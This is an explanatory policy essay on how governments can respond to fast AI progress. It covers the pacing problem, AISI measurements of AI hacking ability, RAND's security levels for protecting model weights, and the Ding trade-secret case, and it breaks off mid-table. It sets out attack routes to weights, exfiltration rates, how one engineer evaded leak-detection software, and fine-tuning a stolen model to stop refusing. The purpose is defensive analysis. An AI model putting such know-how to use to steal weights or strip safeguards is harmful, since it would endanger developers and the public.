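# Governing AI under rapid change: what governments can do about theft, hacking and social disorder

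## Why the speed of AI is a problem for governments

Governing artificial intelligence (AI) mostly means governing large models, which are computer systems that learn from large amounts of text, images and program code, and then answer questions, write software or carry out tasks on a computer. A few companies train the most capable models and release new versions every few months. Governments respond through statutes, agencies and budgets, which often take a year or more to change. This difference in speed matters especially for theft, hacking and social disorder, because the damage can happen within days.

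One risk is the theft of models and know-how. An engineer at an AI company, or a spy who has bought the engineer's password, could copy the file containing the company's best model and take it abroad. Another risk is attacks on the computer systems that people depend on. A criminal group could use a model to find flaws in a hospital's network, break in and scramble the patient records, and the hospital would have to cancel operations until it could read them again. The same attack on a bank would delay wages and rent payments. A third risk is disruption of work and public order. If several large employers in one region switched to software for handling customers' calls within the same few months, twenty thousand people could apply for unemployment benefit at offices that normally see a few hundred new claims a week.

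These examples are invented, but people stole secrets, broke into computers and lost their trades long before large AI models existed. AI may change how quickly such harms happen and how many happen at once, which matters because public bodies plan for an expected load.

### What a thief gets with a model's weights

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A large model has billions of them. To answer a question, the model turns the words into numbers and combines these with the weights, through many layers of multiplication and addition, to calculate a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training usually starts from random weights. A program gives the model a passage, measures how badly the model predicted what came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over enormous amounts of text. When training ends, most of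 what the developer paid for in computing time is stored in one or more files that fit on a few portable drives.

Copying that file gives someone a model the company can't control, whereas an illegal copy of a word processor mostly costs its maker a sale. Companies with the most capable models generally don't hand out copies. They keep the weights on computers they control and let customers send in questions over the internet, so they can refuse a request, close an account, keep a record of misuse or correct a fault for everybody at once. Someone who has the weights can avoid these controls, and can also train the model a little further until it stops refusing dangerous requests, at a small fraction of the original cost. They still need suitable chips and some software to run the model.

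A competent programmer can learn how a product works by reading its source code, but nobody can learn nearly as much by reading the weights of a large model. Someone who steals the weights can use the model but does not learn how to build its successor, so the stolen model becomes outdated as better ones come out, perhaps quickly. However, a court order cannot reliably recover it. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone may download, accept the same loss of control when they release them.

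### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Writers on technology policy call the difficulty of regulating fast-moving technology the pacing problem. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on the policy blog Technology Liberation Front, defines it as innovation increasingly outpacing laws and regulations. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), Marchant, Allenby and Herkert wrote that computing power had grown exponentially for decades and DNA sequencing had followed a similar path, while legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower to react.

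In one of the book's examples, from American air pollution law, Congress tied its requirements for cleaner air to a particular ozone standard, although the same statute obliges the Environmental Protection Agency to update that standard periodically. After an update, enforcing the old requirements unchanged would make no sense. Congress could have avoided this by expecting scientific knowledge to change, which required no special foresight about technology. Several of the book's remedies follow from this, including sunset clauses (which end a statute on a set date), compulsory reviews, faster rule-making, and broad principles in place of detailed rules.

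In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, described a deeper difficulty. He argued that to avoid a technology's bad effects, somebody must know that it has or will have them, and it must be possible to change the technology. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. When a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows enough about the harm to justify acting. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as he wrote in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

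*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 designers could easily have changed it, but they could not foresee air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today everyone can see the effects, but so many other things depend on the car that changing it means changing them too. Collingridge put little faith in better forecasts and advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo at little expense.

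Croy likes the aim but finds a gap in the argument. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and deciding how much to spend takes some forecast of how bad the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said nobody has. Croy answers that ignorance comes in degrees. A planner in 1990 could say far more about the likely effects of the electric car than anyone in 1908 could say about the petrol car.

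For the three risks here, AI looks more like the electric car. Governments know what happens when hackers break into a hospital's computers, and roughly what happens when a benefits office receives fifty times its usual claims. They do not know when these things will happen, or how often. Collingridge's advice to keep decisions reversible still has some use here. For example, a company can first give a powerful model to selected users and withdraw it if something goes wrong, which it cannot do once it has published the weights.

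### Whether the old law is enough

Some lawyers deny that legislatures need to hurry. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, accepts that law lags behind technology, which is known as the pacing problem. Before American agencies can issue a rule, they must analyse its costs and benefits, take public comments and prepare for lawsuits, and a rule that fits one product may be useless by the time it takes effect. He concludes that lawmakers should mostly leave new technology alone. In his view, general law on negligence, defective products, fraud and defamation already covers AI, because it depends on what people did and whom they harmed, regardless of the technology they used.

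The argument depends on the difference between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule. Lawmakers set it in advance, so drivers know what is allowed, but changing it requires a new law. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Judges decide afterwards what was reasonable for the vehicle in the case, so the law doesn't need to be amended when vehicles change.

Dickinson admits that fault is hard to prove when a self-driving car's software misreads the road and nobody can point to a particular design error. But courts have faced this problem before. They can hold a manufacturer liable without proof of fault, or they can presume negligence when an accident ordinarily wouldn't happen without it, and leave the defendant to show otherwise. In the litigation over sudden acceleration in Toyota cars, a federal court let claims go forward although the plaintiff's expert could not identify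 the exact software bug. Fairfield is even more confident in *Runaway Technology*, arguing that law can keep up with technology and is often far ahead of it.

Dickinson uses the history of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American statute against hacking, to argue against technology-specific statutes. The history supports that argument, but it is less reassuring about speed, because it also shows how long judges can take to settle what a statute means. The Act dates from the 1980s and covers anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer. Courts disagreed for decades about whether this included a person who had permission to use a database but used it for an improper purpose. The Supreme Court settled the question only in 2021, in the case of a police officer who had searched a licence plate database for personal reasons.

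Liability is a limited remedy for the three risks because it requires a defendant who has done something wrongful and whom a court can reach. Foreign intelligence services that steal model weights are unlikely to pay damages, and so are most gangs that lock up hospital records. An employer who dismisses staff because software is cheaper has ordinarily not wronged them. Dickinson himself says that people whom nobody has wronged have no claim, so help for them has to come from somewhere else.

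Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, is wary of describing law and technology as being in a race, which treats the progress of each as measurable. She separates four complaints that people tend to treat as one: a new activity may need its own law, it may be unclear how an existing rule applies, the rule may cover too much or too little, or the reason for it may have disappeared. She argues that technology-neutral statutes can help with existing technologies, but that keeping the law in good order as new ones arrive takes courts, agencies and law reform bodies. On her view, a shortage of officials who understand AI could matter more than the lack of an AI statute.

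### Eighteen months in law and in software

A recent Illinois law shows how long AI rules can take to apply after they are passed. The governor signed the AI safety law on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Skadden's briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its requirement for yearly independent audits starts on 1 January 2028, just under 18 months after the signing. The earlier laws of California and New York lack this requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

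The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how fast AI models are improving at hacking. It tests them on tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program, and estimates how long a human expert would need for each task. From a model's successes and failures, AISI calculates the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time, with a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the American company Anthropic, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that, as of February 2026, the length of task that models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

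A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(18/*d*) in 18 months. If *d* is 4.7, the factor is about 14. As an illustration, a task length of 16 minutes would grow to a little under four hours.

The result depends heavily on the estimated doubling time. In November 2025, AISI estimated it at 8 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by the firm Lyptus Research, with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. For software tasks in general, AISI derives a figure of 4.2 months from the data of METR, a research non-profit.

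| Estimate | Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.3 | about 5 times |
| Lyptus Research, cyber, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 3.2 | about 9 times |
| AISI, cyber, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 3.8 | about 14 times |
| The same, leaving out any one model | 4.1 to 5.0 months | 3.6 to 4.4 | 12 to 21 times |
| METR data, software | 4.2 months | 4.3 | about 20 times |

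The AISI suite covers only some of the skills that a real attack needs, so a model that can complete tasks fourteen times as long is not necessarily fourteen times as dangerous. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, the longest would take 12 hours, and AISI has few timings of actual people for these six. AISI also warns that its curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. The curve could be wrong in either direction. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, came out well above it, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

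A model's success in tests also doesn't show that it would cause harm in practice. AISI runs longer simulations in which a model attacks a small company network, and a later version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. But the simulated network had no defences, and the model started with a foothold inside it. Real hospitals vary in how well they are defended, and their security staff, where they have any, can use similar models to find flaws before attackers do.

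Creating or changing a legal duty is slow, though part of the delay is useful because it gives developers time to prepare. Once a duty exists, it can work quickly. According to the summary in Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), the Illinois law requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

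### What governments can do, and what to ask of each case

Governments have a fairly short list of instruments, and they often combine several:

- Criminal law punishes people who steal files or break into computers. It mostly works after the event, on people whom the police can identify and arrest.
- Duties on companies make developers, or the operators of critical systems, do something beforehand, such as protect weights, test models or report incidents.
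- Standards set out good practice in enough technical detail for someone to check it. They are usually voluntary until a law or a contract demands them.
- Export control requires a licence before certain goods, software or know-how may leave the country.
- Sharing of information lets whoever has seen an attack warn the next likely victim, sometimes within hours, provided that the two trust each other.
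- Public purchasing makes security a condition of government contracts. It can move faster than legislation but binds only firms that want the business.
- Direct help to people means money, retraining or advice for those who lose their income.
- Preparation for emergencies means spare staff, backup systems and rehearsed plans. It costs money every year, including the years when nothing happens.

A government that responds quickly to new technology can still choose the wrong instrument. In November 1811, English textile workers who called themselves followers of General Ludd began to smash the machines that were driving them out of business, destroying about 1,100 in three months. According to the foreword to the book by Marchant and colleagues, the government made machine-breaking a hanging offence and sent in the army, and the authorities hanged at least 24 men and transported 44 to Australia.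 The government applied criminal law quickly, but this did nothing about the lost livelihoods that had set off the raids.

Four questions can be used to compare cases as different as a stolen file and a flood of benefit claims: who knew first, when the government knew, what it could do with the powers, money and staff it had that day, and how long that took. The questions are based on Collingridge's two conditions, since somebody has to know of the harm while it is still possible to act. A government that learns of a theft from a newspaper a year later needs better sources of information, while one that hears the next morning but has no power to act needs a different law.

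## Protecting model weights: RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the non-profit American research organisation RAND, examines how somebody could steal an advanced model's weights and what a company must do to prevent it. The researchers interviewed 32 people, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists in information security. They focused on weights partly because of how much money a thief saves by stealing them. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, the report's lead author estimated that a thief avoids at least hundreds of millions of dollars in costs and can then run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

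Weights are also easier to guard than the know-how behind them, because an engineer can remember a model's design and describe it to others but can't memorise a trillion numbers. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* therefore deals with know-how separately.

### Thirty-eight ways to reach a file

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights, and sorts them into nine categories. Four of the categories are ordinary hacking. An attacker can run code on a company's machines through a software flaw (four vectors), obtain a password or other credentials (four), break the system that checks credentials (four), or bypass that system, for instance by finding a second copy of the weights that a researcher left on a badly protected server (three). Five vectors are specific to AI, such as planting malicious code in the software that developers use for training,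 or reconstructing a model from its answers. Three involve eavesdropping and similar access to closed networks, including reading the faint radio signals that computers give off. Seven are physical, from a planted USB device to an armed break-in or a military takeover. Three go through suppliers, and the remaining five go through people, whom an attacker can bribe, blackmail or place in the company as job applicants.

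Most of these attacks have already happened. The attack on LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years. Anyone can buy a USB cable for $180 that gives full remote control of a device. Masked thieves had raided a data centre in Chicago more than once by 2007. These routes are so different that closing one does little about the others. For example, a company that updates its software every day could still unknowingly hire a spy.

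RAND grades each attack operation by its operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, based on the money, skill, staff and existing access behind it. The same intelligence agency can therefore run an OC4 operation against a minor target and an OC5 operation against the target it wants most. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an OC5 operation to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion.

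The experts then scored each attack vector for each grade, from 1 (hardly feasible) to 5. Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with basic security, so a low score can understate the risk if many groups try. An attack with a one-in-ten chance of success has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for everyone up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that has worried only about criminals has had no reason to defend against them.

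### The five levels

Each security level corresponds to one grade of attacker, and a company at any level must also have done everything the lower levels require.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random (OC1) | Encrypted weights in an ordinary cloud data centre, two-step login, a log of who opened the file, software updates within two weeks |
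| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | Weights on servers only and never on laptops, physical security keys for login, outside testers, a response team on call at all hours |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees (OC3) | A few central copies, no direct reading of weights through ordinary access, two people to approve sensitive code, background checks, two independent layers of defence |
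| SL4 | Standard operations of the leading intelligence agencies (OC4) | Separate machines for the weights, a hardware limit on outgoing data, encryption during use, no phones nearby, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first (OC5) | A completely isolated network, armed guards, nobody ever alone with the machines, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

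SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, a company has to assume that one of its own researchers may be a thief, or that a thief has taken over a researcher's computer. Researchers therefore work through a program that answers their questions without showing the weights. Such a program is hard to write because even a function that returns a single weight, chosen by its position in the file, could reveal all of them if someone ran it a trillion times. Many popular tools for finding faults in models or studying how they work could not be used this way, because they need the full weights. Researchers who need direct access have to go to a room with an isolated network and no way of carrying storage devices in or out. RAND suggests that at most 50 people should have this access, and at most 20 should be able to copy the weights.

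At SL4 the company builds the most important protections into hardware instead of relying on software. One example is confidential computing, in which a chip keeps the weights encrypted and decrypts them only inside a protected area that runs approved code. An attacker who had taken over the rest of the computer would find only encrypted data. The experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, but in 2024 it was not ready for large-scale use on AI chips, and existing versions did not protect against someone with physical access to the chip.

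The number of independent layers doubles from SL3 to SL4 and again from SL4 to SL5. A layer counts as independent if the company believes it would hold after every other layer had failed. Testers attack each layer separately. If an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through two is one in a hundred, and through four, one in ten thousand. These odds hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off all four, an attacker can get past them all by compromising that administrator.

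RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. One measure it proposed was a sealed device that holds the weights and returns the model's answers but cannot output the weights. As far as the researchers knew, no such device existed. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Above SL3, some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state.

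### Limits on outgoing data

Large models take a long time to copy over a slow connection, and a company can slow the connection on purpose. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual weights), stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second but about 93 days at 1 megabit per second, which gives the security team a fair chance of noticing the theft.

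Compression shortens this, because models still work fairly well when each weight is rounded to four bits, which halves the file in this example. Many large models also consist of partly separate sections, called experts, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. It advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its full size.

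| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model, one byte per parameter | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| The whole model, rounded to four bits | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 46 days |
| A quarter of the rounded model | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| A tenth of the original size | 100 GB | 13 minutes | 9 days |

A limit of 1 megabit per second would be too generous for this model, because nine days is not long to detect and stop a skilled intruder. RAND suggests much lower limits. One option at SL3 is to let researchers run any code they like on a server that sends out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. Copying the full terabyte at that rate would take about 285 years. At SL4, RAND suggests that all connections together carry no more than about 5% of the model's size per year, so copying the full model would take 20 years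 and copying the useful tenth would take two.

Insiders weaken these limits because they have permission to send data. RAND mentions a monthly allowance of 1 GB for each of perhaps 50 researchers. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to take out a terabyte. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months, or two months for the useful tenth. An insider who maintains the network might also be able to raise the limit, so RAND wants the limit built into the hardware, for example with cables that cannot carry more.

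The limit doesn't stop a thief with physical access, who could copy the whole terabyte to a portable drive in 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second and walk out with it. The company therefore also has to remove the USB ports or glue them shut, keep phones and drives out of the room, and make sure nobody works there alone.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits are practical, because they allow so little output. Five per cent of a terabyte per year is about 1,600 bytes per second, or roughly 400 tokens of plain text, enough for perhaps ten or twenty customers reading answers at the same time. A public chatbot serves far more. The limit suits a model used mainly inside the company, where people can take out its conclusions and leave most of its output behind. It also works only if dangerous models stay large, because a thief could send a model of a few gigabytes out through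 almost any useful connection.

### What the SL5 standard adds

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025 with about 100 engineers and security specialists from AI companies, government and data centre firms. Their first draft, from March 2026, covers the parts of SL5 that take longest to prepare. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to do so. The draft is a set of additions to a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which many high-security organisations already follow.

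Thiergart and colleagues' standard covers model weights, research software, the data that goes into a model and the answers that come out. It deals with sabotage as well as theft. They have in mind a company whose AI systems do much of its research, so a model's most valuable use is internal.

In their design, the company has a network with no outside connections, which can link several sites through encrypted lines. Inside it are smaller zones called weight enclaves, each within a single building. Training and any other work that needs the weights themselves happen there. Programmers test code elsewhere, the company signs it cryptographically, and the enclave's machines run only signed code. Experiments that AI models devise and run take place on confined machines elsewhere in the network, so that researchers can still try things out quickly. Hardware limits how much data can leave each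 enclave, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives.

This causes a serious problem for companies that train one model in several data centres at once, because the sites normally exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues suggest carrying drives between sites once a day, but they call the idea speculative and accept that such training may become infeasible. They have also not settled how much data an enclave should be able to send out.

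Companies have to start work on the buildings, the chips and staff vetting before a threat becomes urgent. The buildings would follow US rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence, with unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio signals, and pairs of interlocking doors. The rules forbid windows unless safety codes require them. Adding all this to a data centre that is already running would be slow and expensive.

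Chips take longer still, because the manufacturer must include the security features before the design goes to the factory. The standard requires a chip that can block access from the computer it is installed in, even if an attacker controls that computer. Thiergart and colleagues found that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and that commercial designs aren't meant to stop physical attacks. To influence the design, a company must ask for better chips several years before it needs them.

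Vetting means checking whether employees are trustworthy and repeating the check regularly. The draft divides jobs into five sensitivity levels. Employees fill in a long questionnaire modelled on the one for US security clearances, and for the two highest levels the company also interviews them and their references. Only people at the top level may enter the protected areas without an escort, and they must always go in at least two at a time.

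Nobody can yet reliably detect training data that an attacker has altered to make a model misbehave, so the draft standard tells companies to keep new data in a separate area for checking and asks them to fund research. The draft also lets a company's own security chief certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether that gives any real assurance.

### How well OpenAI and Anthropic protect their weights

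On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (The Free Press Journal, 2026).

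The rating is approximate. RAND offered its levels as benchmarks for discussion, not as a complete standard or a system for certifying companies, and its experts disagreed about some details of SL3. Two careful assessors could therefore rate the same company differently. The rating also describes the strength of a company's defences and is not evidence that anyone has breached them.

Anthropic has said much the same about itself. In its August 2026 risk report, it acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against state hackers using advanced techniques, according to The Free Press Journal. It said it was investing in stronger protection and that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. The admission is more convincing than the comparison, because a company gains little by admitting its own weakness but has an interest in saying its competitors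 are no better. The admission about insiders matters for the rating because SL3 includes stopping them.

The admission fits what Anthropic had promised earlier. In an older version of its safety policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic aimed to protect certain models against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, its own employees and, among state programmes, only those that use broad, untargeted techniques. It expected to need a higher standard later against states that specifically targeted its weights.

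OpenAI told the Financial Times that protecting its models was a core priority and that it used several layers of defence, including AI, according to *Ευάλωτα σε κρατικές κυβερνοεπιθέσεις τα συστήματα της OpenAI και της Anthropic* in the Cypriot newspaper Politis. RAND requires two independent layers for SL3 and four for SL4, so OpenAI's description is compatible with SL3 but is little evidence either way on SL4.

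Companies have known about the gap for some time. RAND described it in 2024 after interviewing security staff from the leading developers. OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head of information security both contributed to the SL5 draft. Outsiders relied on what the companies chose to publish and on two unnamed sources.

### What the lack of known thefts can show

RAND found one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had permanently leaked. The weights of a Meta language model appeared online in 2023, and in January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that came close to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. The public learned of both leaks because someone posted the files online, but a spy would have kept the theft secret.

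A lack of reported thefts is stronger evidence against the kinds of theft that usually become public. Suppose, as an illustration, that there was a 20% chance last year that a foreign state stole a leading company's weights, and that one in ten such thefts becomes public within a year. If no theft is reported, the chance falls only to about 18%. A criminal gang would try to sell the file or demand a ransom, so suppose that nine in ten thefts by gangs become public within a year. If the chance of such a theft was also 20%, it falls to about 2% when none is reported.

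The lack of public reports is therefore fairly good evidence that criminals are not selling the weights of leading models, but poor evidence that states have not stolen them. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Skilled intruders often stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. A company may not know that its weights were copied, because the original file is still there, and if it does know, it has commercial reasons not to tell anyone.

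None of this shows that secret thefts have happened. States may have found it cheaper to train their own models, use open-weight ones or train on the answers of a rival's model. They may also value a source inside the company who can pass on new methods every month more than a model that soon goes out of date.

Better data would help. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, sent letters to AI companies asking for data on attempted theft. Data on attempts is more useful than data on successful thefts, because there should be more attempts and a company can count the ones it has stopped. But the count would depend on how hard each company looks, so one with good detection might report hundreds of attempts while a careless one reports none. Companies also don't have to answer a letter from a single member of Congress, whereas a committee can issue a subpoena.

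### Security against speed

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), told the Financial Times that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen puts more weight on what the state should give the companies, including classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. She also concedes the main objection to stronger protection, which is that it could slow the development of models. According to Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Rosen said it would mean isolating systems, tightening control of suppliers and limiting employees' access.

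Today, a researcher who suspects a fault in a model can open the weights, run a test and see the result within minutes. In a weight enclave, she would first have to write the test elsewhere, have it checked and signed, and wait. She could not install a new tool from the internet or take the work home. Any follow-up test would have to go through the same process.

Whether isolation is worth it for the company depends on how much delay it causes and how much theft it prevents. Suppose a company is eight months ahead of a foreign rival, a theft of its weights would wipe out that lead, and isolation lowers the chance of theft from 40% to 10%. Without isolation the expected lead is 0.6 × 8, or 4.8 months. With isolation and a delay of *d* months it is 0.9 × (8 − *d*). The two are equal when *d* is about 2.7, so on these invented numbers the company should accept any shorter delay. In practice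 nobody knows the probabilities, but engineers see the delay every day, so managers will tend to give it more weight.

The calculation also leaves out other people's losses. If a criminal or a hostile state uses a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals bear most of the losses, so a company that considers only its own will spend less on security than is best for the public. Its domestic competitors would also gain if it alone slowed down. Both problems support Neuberger's position. A duty on all frontier developers would make each of them pay for protection without putting any of them at a disadvantage at home, though it would not bind developers abroad.

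A legal duty would still need to set a level that companies can reach, and SL5 requires chips that nobody sells yet. Full SL3 is a more realistic minimum, since RAND described only SL5 as currently impossible and the two companies are reportedly close to SL3 already. For the higher levels, a government could require early steps, such as suitable new buildings and orders for better chips, and decide later whether to isolate a model. These steps would cost money but slow research very little in the meantime. Some state and European laws already touch on the security of weights.

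### What only a government can provide

A rich company can buy most of what the levels require. It can put up shielded buildings, hire armed guards and recruit former intelligence officers to test its defences. It can pay a chip manufacturer to change a design, if it asks early enough.

An AI company cannot buy current secret intelligence. An intelligence agency that has broken into a foreign spy service's communications may know which company that service is targeting, which supplier it plans to go through and which unknown software flaw it intends to use. With that information, the company's security team could check one supplier this week instead of all of them over a year. Agencies share such intelligence reluctantly because a leaked warning can reveal how they obtained it.

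Vetting is another gap, because a private employer can check court records and call references but can't see intelligence files on an applicant's foreign contacts. Thiergart and colleagues consider private vetting inherently limited and think companies may need classified contracts, information-sharing arrangements or a new law to improve it. They also note that privacy law in California and Illinois may restrict how closely a company can monitor its employees. Requiring government clearances would create other difficulties, because AI companies employ many people from abroad who might not qualify, and losing them would slow research.

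The US government also controls access to some equipment. Only public bodies and their contractors can get the encryption devices that the NSA certifies for the most sensitive traffic, and a programme for trusted chip manufacturing has similar restrictions. Government inspectors could certify a company's buildings, which would give more assurance than approval by the company's own security chief.

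Government help does not guarantee security, though. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that spent heavily on security and still suffered severe breaches. Closer cooperation would also give the government more influence over a company and more knowledge of its models, which some employees and foreign customers would dislike.

These kinds of help also differ in speed. New powers to vet staff could take years, and a building can't be certified until it is built. A warning about an operation already under way could reach a company the same day, if someone on its security team has the clearance to read it.

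## Insiders and trade secrets: the Google and OpenAI cases

Protecting a model's weights does little to stop an employee from taking the know-how behind them. Federal prosecutors in San Francisco have charged two engineers accused of secretly gathering confidential information at their own companies. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, formerly of Google, in January 2026, but a judge later overturned half the verdict. Abdulrahman Alfozan, formerly of OpenAI, has pleaded not guilty.

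### How Ding copied Google's files

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains large models. He began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account on 21 May 2022, according to the indictment summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft of Artificial Intelligence-Related Trade Secrets*. He pasted the contents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those. Prosecutors said this method got past the software Google had to stop confidential data from leaving its network.

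He continued for about eleven months. Prosecutors counted 500 files in the first indictment. Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* reports their later count as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. The trade secrets among them concerned the hardware and software for training models, including the design of Google's own chips, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

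Meanwhile Ding was working for other companies. In June 2022 a Chinese start-up offered him the job of chief technology officer, and he spent five months in China, where he met investors. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. In one document, the company promised to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. In December 2023, while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he appeared to be at work. That month, less than two weeks before resigning, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer.

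The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting and reporting the theft. The Justice Department's announcements of the arrest and the verdict leave out how Google did so. Courthouse News Service describes Google as closing in on Ding in December 2023, 19 months after the first upload. Federal agents arrested him on 6 March 2024.

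### Why the judge overturned the espionage verdict

The jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. It deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* called the verdict the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria later acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts.

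To prove espionage, prosecutors had to show that when Ding stole the secrets, he intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. They had told the jury that he stole them between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence about the government came from later in 2023. By then he had applied to a Shanghai government programme that recruits skilled people, and prosecutors said he hoped to work with two state-controlled organisations. Chhabria said he found it very hard to infer Ding's intention in April from what he did in September or October.

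Prosecutors might have avoided the problem by treating the December 2023 download as a separate theft, since Ding was already seeking state support by then. The judge told them they had not put that case to the jury. He wrote in his order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

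For the seven thefts, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, two years of supervised release and restitution of about $189,000. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low for Ding's conduct. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. The Justice Department has appealed the acquittal and Ding has appealed his conviction, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

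| Event | Date | Months since the first upload |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 6 March 2024 | 21 |
| Verdict | 29 January 2026 | 44 |
| Acquittal on the espionage counts | 20 August 2026 | 51 |
| Sentence | 1 September 2026 | 51 |
| Sanctions on five Chinese entities | 19 October 2026 | 53 |

### Theft, espionage and civil suits

Under US federal law, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because competitors don't know it and can't easily discover it by proper means. Proper means include working something out independently or buying a product and taking it apart. Chip designs can qualify as trade secrets, and so can the terms of a business deal. Ding's lawyers argued that his documents did not meet the definition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*, and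 the jurors had to mark which documents met it.

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two crimes, which differ mainly in what the thief intends.

| What prosecutors must prove | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Knowingly taking, copying or passing on a trade secret without permission | The same |
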